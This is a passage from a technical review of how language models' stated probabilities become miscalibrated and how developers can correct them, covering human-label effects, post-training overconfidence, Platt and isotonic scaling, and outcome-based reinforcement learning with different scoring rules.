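Dai and colleagues tested the effect of human labels by training the same system with and without them. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a one-billion-parameter language model that reads a question and a larger model's forecast. It returns a spread of possible probabilities, and the average is the corrected forecast. One version learned only from outcomes, while the other also learned to match the spread of human forecasts. For Polymarket questions, which made up about three-quarters of the test set, they used the range of market prices over time as the spread of human forecasts.

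Adding the human data improved the Brier score for all seven larger models, but only by 0.001 to 0.003. It also made the calibrator slightly better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The effect on calibration was unclear, as the expected calibration error fell for four models and rose for three. With Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, it fell from 0.036 to 0.027 in the main comparison but rose from 0.030 to 0.036 in a separate comparison with fewer training runs. The human forecasts thus added information without visibly adding an error. They were also much more accurate than the models' forecasts on the training questions, with a Brier score of 0.085 compared with the models' average of 0.196.

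Dai and colleagues then deliberately distorted the human forecasts and retrained the calibrator, still including the true outcomes. The table shows the expected calibration error for forecasts from two of the larger models.

| Change to the human forecasts | A 20% forecast becomes | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Halve the distance from 50% | 35% | 0.174 | 0.190 |
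| Increase the distance from 50% by half | 5% | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Add 10 points | 30% | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| Subtract 10 points | 10% | 0.030 | 0.035 |

A rough calculation suggests that the calibrator reproduced almost all of the pull toward 50%. Only 17% of the test events happened. If the undistorted forecasts averaged 17%, halving their distance from 50% would raise the average to 33.5%, and the calibration error would be at least 0.165. The observed error with Claude's forecasts was 0.174. Training on outcomes did not prevent this, perhaps because each question has only one outcome, while the human forecasts show where the whole spread should lie.

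Lowering the forecasts or making them more extreme did no such harm. Dai and colleagues explain that most test events did not happen, so these changes moved forecasts toward the most common outcome. This difference matters for rare events because overstated chances are the error that did carry over to the model.

These distortions were far larger than those in real markets. Halving the distance from 50%, for example, turns 1% into 25.5%. The calibrator is also a separate program whose design forces it to match a distribution, so a chat model that writes its own probabilities might absorb less of the distortion.

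Human forecasts can shape a model's errors even when the model is never given those forecasts. In a 2024 project cited by Dai and colleagues, Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on cases where the model had beaten the human crowd. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the crowd says 70%. A forecast of 90% beats the crowd if the event happens, which it does 70% of the time, while a forecast of 50% beats the crowd only the other 30% of the time. Selecting forecasts that beat the crowd therefore favors ones that are too bold, unless the developer corrects for this.

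Training on human choices is another possible source of error. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. Comparing its stated probabilities with those of the original Llama would show whether learning to predict people's choices also changes a model's estimates of how likely events are.

### Post-training and overconfidence

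Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that post-training damages calibration. They rely mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, and point out that none of the nine newer model reports they reviewed includes calibration results. Most of the other evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. After further training with *direct preference optimization*, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, the model was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that preference training lacks the proper scoring rule used in learning to predict text, the logarithmic score, and so can make a favored answer far more probable than is warranted.

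*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B as it was trained on example answers, then on preferences, then with rewards for answers that a program had checked. The model's next-word probabilities became more concentrated at every stage. A model that answers better should also be more confident, so this doesn't prove that calibration got worse. Lovering and colleagues' test is cleaner because the prompt determines the right probabilities. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a next-word probability of 99.7%, when the right probability was about 50%. Across the eight open models, instruction tuning made the probabilities much too concentrated.

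Wagner and Abend's point about guessing applies here, because "red" is the best single guess. But Lovering and colleagues told the tuned models to match the numbers in the prompt, and several favored either the first or the second color listed, regardless of the numbers. Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), reports that GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the first one listed.

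These results concern next-word probabilities. For stated confidence, the studies already described disagree on whether post-training makes calibration better or worse.

Human ratings may be one cause of overconfidence, since reward models penalize expressed doubt. But the reward models that Ulmer and colleagues describe also preferred plain statements to ones with phrases such as "I am certain", so raters may just prefer plain answers. A model trained on such ratings would learn to leave out "probably", though the probability it gives when asked for one might not change.

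Overconfidence can also survive training that involves no ratings. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes an OLMo 2 model that stated its confidence while training on questions. The reward depended only on whether its answers were correct, so nothing pushed the stated confidence down. The model ended with 61.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.38, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. An error that appears or persists during post-training therefore does not necessarily come from humans.

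### When post-training could cause hedging instead

Alur and colleagues suspect that training to please raters makes forecasts too moderate. If so, the calibration slope should be above 1, whereas overconfidence would put it below 1. The claims of excessive moderation and overconfidence could both be right, because they mostly concern different tasks.

Human ratings could make a model too sure of its factual answers and too cautious in its forecasts. A rater may see doubt in a factual answer as a sign that the model doesn't know. Raters usually can't check the outcome of a forecast, so they have to judge how reasonable it sounds, and a 3% chance of a disaster may look more responsible than a 0.1% chance. This is a conjecture, since the studies of reward models examined expressions such as "maybe", not competing numerical forecasts.

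The difficulty of the training questions could also matter. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model before and after further training meant to improve its stated confidence. Its calibration error fell from 42.5 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024, which has hard competition problems, but rose from 3.4 to 30.6 points on GSM8K, which has easy school problems. After the training, the model got 94.6% of the GSM8K problems right, so overconfidence could explain at most 5.4 points of the error there, and the rest must be underconfidence.

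Questions about rare events resemble easy problems, because "no" is almost always the right answer. A model that had learned a level of doubt suited to hard questions might be 95% sure of "no" when it should be 99% sure. It would then give a 1% event a 5% chance, even if its training data contained no human examples of that error.

A tester could separate these explanations by asking every checkpoint how likely an event is and, in a separate conversation, how likely the model's own answer to a factual question is to be right. If preference training causes both errors, that stage should push the slope for events above 1 and the slope for answers below 1. If the difficulty of the training questions is responsible, forecasts of rare events should become more moderate after training on hard questions and less so after training on easy ones.

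### Errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini share

If models learn their errors from the same human sources, models from different developers should make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each forecast's error was the stated probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

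Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster. The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each model's error is calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters give every event a 30% chance, their errors have a correlation of 1, even if 30% is the correct probability every time. If an event surprises everyone, all the models err in the same direction because they lacked the same information, whether or not they share a bias.

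The models' forecasts also differed a good deal, judging by the published scores. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The standard deviation of that difference, calculated from the Brier scores, average errors and correlations, was about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude and about 29 for each of the other pairs. A better test of whether the errors share a source would use questions with known probabilities, where missing information about the outcome can't create a correlation.

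Spiro also compared errors by subject. The table shows by how many percentage points the average forecast exceeded the share of events that happened. The human forecasts are for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the forecasters can't have copied them from ChatGPT.

| Subject | Questions resolved before ChatGPT | Models | People before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
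| Economics | 20 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Health | 34 | 12.1 | −1.6 |
| Society | 31 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Technology | 16 | 24.9 | 25.0 |

The correlation between models and people is 0.87. Spiro reads this as a sign that models inherited human biases, but calls the analysis suggestive rather than conclusive. With only five subject areas, the p-value is 0.053. The result also depends heavily on technology, since the correlation falls to 0.55 without those 16 questions. Luck can also affect the results for people and models in the same way. If 16 unrelated events each have a 30% chance, the share that happens has a standard error of 11 points, and an unusually low share makes both people and models look too optimistic. For questions resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, though the change was not statistically significant.

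These averages measure a lean toward "yes", not the favorite-longshot bias. A stronger test would compare calibration slopes by subject, with enough questions to see whether models err in the same direction as people in each subject, toward too moderate or too extreme forecasts.

### Ranking the routes

The evidence is strongest for human forecasts used as labels, because when Dai and colleagues changed the labels, the calibrator's errors changed too. A large distortion in the labels can therefore pass to the calibrator, but the undistorted forecasts did no clear harm. Nobody has shown that distorted labels have the same effect on the probabilities that a chat model writes.

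Comparisons of checkpoints show that preference training on human ratings can change a model's confidence, and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. But this evidence mostly concerns answers to factual questions, and it suggests overconfidence, the opposite of the error in the 5% forecast. It also doesn't separate the raters' preferences from the effects of the training method.

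The evidence that errors come from ordinary text is broader but less direct. The swapping experiment suggests that the base model influences later biases. Models also order probability words as people do and, like people, tend to give round numbers. None of these findings connects a human error about rare events in the training text to the same error in a model's forecasts.

The evidence that models learn errors from market prices is weaker than the evidence for other sources, even though the biases in market prices are the best documented. Levy's evaluation gave better scores for closeness to the market, so it can't show whether a model copied the market's bias. Dai and colleagues mixed prices with other forecasts and did not report whether the calibrator's errors varied by subject in the same way as the market's.

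## Correcting the numbers after the model has answered

A developer can correct a model's stated probabilities without knowing whether the error came from people. Knowing whether the model goes wrong in estimating a probability, reporting it or making a choice based on it matters more, because a remedy for one of these errors can make another worse.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

If a model consistently gives 5% to events with a 1% chance, the developer can replace each 5% with 1% without changing the model. This remapping works whether the error is in the model's estimate or in how the model reports it, as long as the new questions resemble those used to measure the error.

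Whether the error is in the model's estimates or in how it reports them matters when the model combines events. In the earlier example, two events each have a 10% chance, the second given the first, and the model states 22% for each. Suppose the developer has a curve that correctly turns 22% into 10%. If the error is in the reporting, the model states 6.6% for both events together, and the curve correctly returns 1%. If the error is in the estimates, the model states 4.8%, and the curve returns about 0.6%, which is too low. In that case the developer should correct each 22% to 10% before multiplying.

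Remapping can't restore information missing from the model's answer. If a model writes 5% for estimates of both 3% and 7%, any correction curve will give both events the same number. To distinguish them, the developer has to ask differently, for instance by allowing decimals. But new formats introduce their own errors. On medical-test problems, Jhang found that a short written calculation left little error, while asking for several weighted estimates increased it.

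Reading next-word probabilities instead of the stated number can also make the estimates less accurate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of answers, where the model had to judge which answer was better. Stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 12 percentage points, and next-word probabilities by 27. When the next-word probabilities favored the first answer most strongly, they averaged 98%, but that answer won only 61% of the time.

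A probe of the model's activations should have to beat the model's stated confidence after correction, not just before it. Sarfati and colleagues made this comparison on competition mathematics, using a model already trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe was better than any other measure at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration error was 0.143, compared with 0.125 for stated confidence after a simple correction.

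If a model's decisions help predict outcomes beyond its stated probability, as they did in tests by Yamin and colleagues, a developer can also add them to the regression that corrects the probability. This may help little with the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to several prompts to infer a single degree of belief about each case, and found that capable models' decisions usually added little information about the outcome beyond that belief. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

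When a model estimates a probability correctly but makes a poor choice with it, it is better to change the decision rule than the probability. Suppose a model correctly gives a warehouse a 1% chance of flooding but would pay $5 for $100 of flood insurance. The developer could get it to pay $1 by lowering the probability to 0.2%, but anyone else who used that number would underestimate the risk. The developer can instead keep the 1% and have an ordinary program compare the price with the expected payout, which is 1% of $100, or $1.

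If the error is in market prices that the model reads, the developer should correct the prices first, using the market's past outcomes. Correcting the model's answer afterwards is harder because the model may rely heavily on the price for one question and ignore it for another. The developer can also hide the price from the model and combine it with the model's forecast later. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this with four open models and existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Combining the two forecasts could improve the Brier score by 0.00153 if the model had not seen the existing forecast, but by only 0.00072 if it had.

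| Fault | Remedy | When the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong estimate | Remap the number; correct the parts before combining them | Events with different errors get the same number |
| Consistent reporting distortion | Remap the number or ask differently | The new format adds its own error |
| Report that leaves out information | Finer answers, a probe, or decisions as an extra input | The model never had the information |
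| Distorted choice | Calculate the decision from the probability | The model's decision used information missing from its stated probability |
| Bettors' tastes in market prices | Correct the prices before the model sees them, or hide them | The bias in new prices differs from the bias in old ones |

### Log-odds scaling

*Log-odds scaling*, also called Platt scaling, uses the calibration line from the first section as a correction. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes the version for forecasts that are already probabilities. The procedure is:

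1. Collect past forecasts and their outcomes, all from the same model, prompt and number of repeated answers.
2. Convert each stated probability p to log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), after setting a limit for answers of 0% and 100%.
3. On the earlier questions, find the a and b that give the best logarithmic score when a + b × x is the corrected log-odds.
4. Convert the corrected log-odds back to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b × x))).
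5. Keep a and b fixed, apply them to later questions, and compare the corrected and uncorrected forecasts there.

Suppose that events a model gave a 5% chance happened 1% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 85% of the time. In log-odds, the line through these two points has a slope b of 1.46 and an intercept a of −0.29. A new forecast of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, which the line corrects to −0.29 + 1.46 × (−0.85) = −1.53, or about 18%. A forecast of 50% becomes 43%, because the model's forecasts are also biased toward "yes". In practice, the regression would use every forecast instead of two groups.

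Some developers fit only the multiplier, without an intercept, so their correction can never move a probability across 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models that were almost certain of their answers but often wrong. For the smallest Gemma 3 model on one set of science questions, a multiplier alone reduced the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262. Adding an intercept reduced it to 0.030.

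The split between earlier and later questions should keep related questions together. If a rise in the stock market settled 30 questions and 15 of them went in each half, a correction fitted to the first 15 could score well on the other 15 just because it had already been fitted to that rise. Tiwari and colleagues fit each correction only on outcomes already known when the new forecast was made. They also don't recalculate old forecasts with later information.

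### Isotonic regression

A correction that is linear in log-odds may not fit the model's errors. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. It starts with the observed frequency at each stated probability and merges neighboring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order.

| Stated | Events / questions | Observed frequency | Isotonic correction |
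|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 / 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 4 / 100 | 4% | 3% |
| 3% | 2 / 100 | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 6 / 100 | 6% | 6% |

In this invented example, events given a 2% chance happened more often than events given a 3% chance. The method therefore merges the two groups, which had 6 events among 200 questions, and gives both a 3% chance. It would have kept them separate if the 3% group had had two more events and the 2% group two fewer.

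This flexibility is most useful with plenty of data. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as able to correct any distortion that preserves order, but more likely to fit noise. Tiwari and colleagues found almost no difference between isotonic regression and log-odds scaling when they corrected the existing forecasts on 4,974 questions, with Brier scores of 0.07556 and 0.07573 respectively.

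On a smaller benchmark, Alur and colleagues got better results from log-odds scaling than from isotonic regression. Log-odds scaling improved their score from 0.1140 to 0.1071 when fitted on other questions from the same benchmark, and isotonic regression improved it to 0.1097. When they fitted the corrections on a different benchmark, the scores were 0.1104 with log-odds scaling and 0.1134 with isotonic regression, which lost most of its benefit.

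Isotonic regression also removes distinctions between forecasts. In *Provable Limits*, it reduced an average of 20.2 different confidence levels to 5.3, while log-odds scaling kept them all. Losing these distinctions matters near 0, where a model may already use only a few numbers. If no event has happened in the lowest group, isotonic regression sets that group's forecasts to exactly 0%, and the first event there produces an infinite logarithmic score.

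Small groups make this more likely. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to correcting one model's confidence scores, warns that isotonic regression has no built-in minimum group size. The guide's simpler method, which sorts forecasts into bins, requires at least ten per bin. But ten is far too few for rare events, since the observed frequency in a bin of ten can only be a multiple of 10%.

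### What the √3 multiplier does to rare events

A developer without past outcomes may be tempted to borrow a multiplier. The √3 used in the AIA Forecaster improved its Brier score, although the same multiplier worsened the forecasts of a newer model. It changes unlikely events much more than it may seem from its effect near 50%:

| Stated | After multiplying the log-odds by √3 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 33% |
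| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.035% |

If the model's original 1% was right, the events will happen almost 29 times as often as the corrected probability implies. The expected logarithmic score worsens from 0.056 to 0.080, an increase of more than 40%. The expected Brier score barely changes, from 0.00990 to 0.00999.

A developer who chooses corrections by Brier score could therefore make forecasts near 0% and 100% much worse without noticing. Suppose the multiplier also correctly raises a forecast from 60% to 67%. The Brier gain from that one change would offset the damage to about 50 1% forecasts that were already accurate. Under the logarithmic score, the damage to just one of those 1% forecasts would outweigh the gain from two such changes.

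A theorem that Sun and colleagues use helps explain this. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss of hypothetical decision-makers who each act when the probability exceeds their own threshold, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Changing a probability from 1% to 0.035% affects only those with thresholds between the two numbers, who make up less than 1% of the total. But an insurer of rare disasters may make all its decisions in that range.

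*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) raises a related objection to using squared error to judge estimates of how often a model produces a rare output. Squared error penalizes a tenfold mistake much less at 0.01% than at 1%. The paper proposes a family of proper scores that penalize the same proportional mistake about equally at both levels and remain finite if the estimate is zero. Nobody has yet shown that using these scores to choose corrections improves the probabilities that models state for real events.

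Using the multiplier also assumes that 50% is the right center. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) instead uses the average outcome as the pivot and moves forecasts away from it. Suppose only 1% of events of some type happen, and a well-informed but too cautious model gives one of them 5%. That forecast is already above the average, so moving it further from 1% means raising it. With a multiplier of √3, the 5% becomes 15% if the pivot is 1%, but 0.6% if the pivot is 50%. Log-odds scaling can fit the pivot through its intercept, whereas a borrowed multiplier leaves it at 50%.

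Correcting each answer separately can also make related answers less consistent. If a model gives 60% to an event and 30% to its complement, the multiplier turns these into 67% and 19%, and their sum falls from 90% to 86%. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the multiplier increased the average squared inconsistency between complementary answers by 61%. The developer should therefore combine the two answers before scaling them.

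### Seven models before and after correction

The largest gains from log-odds scaling come from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models results from related experiments, then asked how likely a hypothesis was to be true. One question was whether a particular drug would increase a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells. They used 2,000 test questions in each of three areas.

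Four of the seven models had no training on the task: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, and the open model Qwen3-30B with and without reasoning. The other three were versions of Qwen3-30B that the researchers trained on outcomes. For each model and area, the researchers fitted a line on half the questions and used it to correct the model's answers to the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Model | Brier score before | After | Gain |
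|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.077 |
| Trained, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.001 |
| Trained, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.001 |
| Trained, direct numerical output | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.007 |

Before the correction, all four untrained models scored worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Yet their answers separated true hypotheses from false ones fairly well. Their poor scores came mostly from the probabilities they gave, which a straight-line correction could fix. The correction couldn't add information missing from their answers, so the best trained model still scored better than Claude Opus 5 after both had been corrected.

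These gains probably overstate what a developer would see in practice. The researchers chose the questions so that half the hypotheses were true, and the usual prompt didn't mention this. The untrained models' answers were too low on average, so part of the correction was learning that half the hypotheses in the test were true.

That part could make forecasts worse elsewhere. Suppose only 5% of such hypotheses are true outside the test, and a model correctly allows for this. A line fitted on the balanced questions would add 2.94 to the model's log-odds, turning 5% into 50% and 1% into 16%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs representative outcomes from the area where the model will be used. The balanced test also provides little evidence of how well a line corrects forecasts of rare events.

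### When one curve cannot fit

A single correction can fail when forecasts on different topics err in opposite directions. Le fitted separate isotonic curves to Kalshi prices by topic and found that a price of 75 cents corresponded to an 88.6% chance in politics but 69.1% in weather. One curve fitted to equal numbers of both would turn 75% into about 79%, which is still too low for politics and even further too high for weather.

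The forecasting system in Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a compromise between one correction and many. It answers questions from nine sources, including prediction markets and public databases. All the sources share a slope and an intercept, and each also has its own offset:

corrected log-odds = a + offset for the source + b × stated log-odds

The fitting procedure penalizes large offsets, so a source with few past questions stays close to the shared line. Murphy reports that the system was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. A separate statistical method answered the DBnomics questions, so these aren't opposite errors of the same language model. But anyone correcting the system's output would still have to deal with both.

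The evidence that offsets help is limited. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, they gave slightly larger gains than ordinary log-odds scaling. Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from correction with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even these results may be optimistic, because the data used for fitting could still include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

An offset also moves every forecast from a source in the same direction. It can correct a lean toward "yes", but if one source's forecasts are too extreme and another's are too moderate, the sources need different slopes. Questions from the same source may also need different corrections. Among the Wikipedia questions, about 99% of those on whether a swimming record would still stand resolved "yes", while almost none of those on new vaccines did. If a model gave the first type 97% and the second 3%, a single Wikipedia offset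 couldn't correct both, because the first forecast would need to go up and the second down.

Separate curves need more data, but a developer can reduce the risk of a poor fit by blending each one with the shared curve. Tiwari and colleagues use this kind of blend to set the weights for combining forecasts. A source with n past questions gets a weight of n/(n + 50) on its own fit and the rest on the shared fit, so at 50 questions each fit counts for half. If a developer used this rule to correct forecasts of rare events, n should be the number of those events that happened, or, for forecasts near 100%, the number that didn't happen. This is because 50 forecasts of 1% would usually include one event or none.

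If a model gives 5% to both a coup with a 1% chance and a bankruptcy with a 9% chance, no function of the stated number can correct both. The correction has to use other information about the question, such as its subject, or take the whole question as input, as the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator does.

### Limits at the extremes

A developer should use the fitted slope only in the range where past outcomes can check it. Suppose the slope is √3 and there are enough events to test it down to forecasts of 10%. At that point the correction lowers the log-odds by 1.61, which divides the odds by five. The developer can keep this shift constant for all lower forecasts:

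| Stated | Slope applied everywhere | Shift held constant below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.035% | 0.2% |

This is still a guess about the lower forecasts, but a less drastic one. Leaving them unchanged would reverse the order of some forecasts, since a stated 9% would stay at 9% while a stated 10% would become 2.2%.

The corrected numbers also need a lower limit that the evidence can support. If none of 300 events in the lowest group happened, the Wilson interval for their frequency runs from 0% to 1.3%. Bringing the upper end down to 0.035% would take about 11,000 unrelated events, none of which happened. A developer with less data can still state a lower probability based on other evidence, such as a long historical record, but the correction alone doesn't justify one.

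A floor can also be too high. Murphy's system limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so it can't distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 2% one, and no later correction can recover the difference. It is better to record the model's original number and apply any limit after the correction.

Before using a correction, the developer should test it on questions later than those used to fit it. The test should include the logarithmic score and a count of how many events occurred among forecasts in narrow bands near 0 and 1. If the overall score improves but forecasts in the lowest band become less accurate, the developer should apply the correction only to probabilities in the middle of the scale.

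### When to refit

A correction belongs to the whole procedure that produced the forecasts. The developer should test it again, and refit it if necessary, after any of these changes:

- a new version of the model, or further training of the same one;
- a different prompt, answer format or amount of reasoning;
- new access to search results or market prices;
- a different number of repeated answers, or a different way of averaging them;
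- a different mix of subjects, deadlines or common and rare events.

Further training can make an old correction harmful. In the biology study, the untrained models needed large corrections and the trained ones almost none, so a correction line fitted to Qwen3 before training would have badly distorted its answers afterwards. The number of repeats also affects the correction, because noise lowers the calibration slope and averaging the log-odds across repeats removes some of that noise.

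After a developer changes the model, none of the new version's forecasts have known outcomes yet. The developer could have it answer old questions, but it may have learned what happened. It is safer to use the uncorrected forecasts until enough new questions resolve. Tiwari and colleagues apply no isotonic correction to their combined forecasts until they have 150 past forecasts with known outcomes. That may be enough for the middle of the scale, but with 150 forecasts of 1%, only one or two of the events would happen.

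The developer can watch for smaller changes by adding up the corrected probabilities and comparing the total with the number of events that happened. If 500 unrelated forecasts average 1%, about five of the events should happen. If the forecasts are accurate, twelve or more would happen in only about one in 180 such sets, so a count that high would be a good reason to stop using the correction and check the data.

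## Training models on outcomes instead of human estimates

Correcting forecasts afterwards leaves the model unchanged, but a developer can also train the model to forecast by scoring its answers against what happened. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several forecasts for each question and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that received higher rewards.

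### What a model learns from outcomes and from prices

On Kalshi, contracts priced at 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time. A model rewarded for matching the price does best by forecasting 5% for these contracts, while a model rewarded with a proper scoring rule that compares forecasts with outcomes does best by forecasting about 3.4%. Outcomes contain no human estimates, so training on them can't pass on the bettors' errors, whatever caused them.

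The model may still have learned human errors from text, and it may see market prices in news articles. But training on outcomes penalizes it for repeating those errors instead of rewarding it, as training on prices does.

Training a model on a mix of outcomes and human estimates passes on part of the human error. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that forecasts whether company takeovers will succeed. The model's training targets blend the outcome with the probability implied by market prices, which has a weight of 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and less as the deal nears its end. At a weight of 0.3, a market-implied probability of 5% for an event with a 3.4% chance would give an average target of 3.9%.

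Developers train on market prices because outcomes are a noisy target. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes this choice as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Levy's experiments seemed to favor prices. One experiment used school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained one copy of a small model on the correct answers. For another copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and set the target to 100 with that probability and to 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first copy gave the correct number about 75% of the time. The second did so about 65% of the time, which was no better than a copy rewarded only for the format of its answers. Models that Levy trained on the outcomes of real events ended up answering 50% to every question.

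These experiments were not a fair test of training on outcomes, because the training method had a flaw that harms calibration. Levy acknowledges the flaw in a note added in October 2026 and has since switched to training on outcomes. A later essay, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, reports that training on prices brought quick gains on heavily traded questions but carried over poorly to others. Levy suspects that the model learned to find good forecasts online instead of reasoning for itself.

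### How a training method can produce overconfidence

The flaw is in the standard form of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO takes the rewards for a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Because of this division, an answer that scores slightly better than the rest of its group can count as much as one that scores far better.

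Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model writes two forecasts, 10% and 1%. With a logarithmic reward, the 1% forecast earns 0.095 more if the event doesn't happen, and the 10% forecast earns 2.30 more if it does. The correct forecast is ahead on average:

0.1 × 2.30 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.145

After the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. The 1% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, so training now favors it even though it is wrong.

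Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed the effect on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with a known chance of "yes". With the division, a minimal model learned to predict 1%, the lowest number available, for every category below 50%, and 99% for every category above it. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of genetic experiments. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although accuracy was nearly the same.

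The same problem occurs in training on real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward. When training included the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the 0–10% or 90–100% range, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers penalized such output.

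Their most accurate system combined seven forecasts from a model trained with another method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 1,265 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190 and a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.202 and 0.093 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 and 0.043. Even biased prices can therefore be more accurate than a model trained on outcomes, possibly because traders know things the model doesn't.

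The runaway overconfidence pushes the calibration slope below 1 even though the training target contains no human estimates, so a slope below 1 does not by itself show that a model inherited its errors from people.

### How much each score penalizes errors near 0

Once the developer removes the division, the choice of score has more influence on what the model learns. The logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 much more heavily than the Brier score does. Saying 3% for a 1% event raises the expected penalty by 0.0004 under the Brier score, as does saying 52% for a fair coin. Under the logarithmic score, the first error raises it by about 0.0092 and the second by about 0.0008.

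Proper scores differ in how heavily they weight errors in each part of the scale. If the true chance is p and the model states s, the expected cost is

∫ (q − p) × w(q) dq, from q = p to q = s

where w(q) is the weight on errors near q. For the Brier score, the weight is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50% and 101 at 1%.

In theory, the choice of score doesn't affect the final result, because all the scores are proper. But training stops after a limited number of noisy updates, so errors that barely affect the score may remain.

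### Five scores, one model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this by training the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different rewards, keeping the other settings the same. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions were about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. About 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. For each training question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training favored those that scored above the average of the eight, without dividing the difference by the standard deviation.

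Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they used the *spherical* score, which weights errors near 50% somewhat more than errors near the ends, and two scores from the *beta* family. Beta(2,8)'s weight peaks at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8)'s is concentrated around 50%. In the table, "tail cost" is the penalty for saying 3% for a 1% event, divided by the penalty for saying 52% for a fair coin. The last column shows how often an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

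| Reward | Tail cost | Calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.559 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 11.5 | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.513 | 74.1% |
| Beta(2,8) | 5.9 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.522 | 73.7% |
| Brier | 1 | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.519 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.527 | 73.5% |
| Beta(8,8) | Almost 0 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 73.7% |

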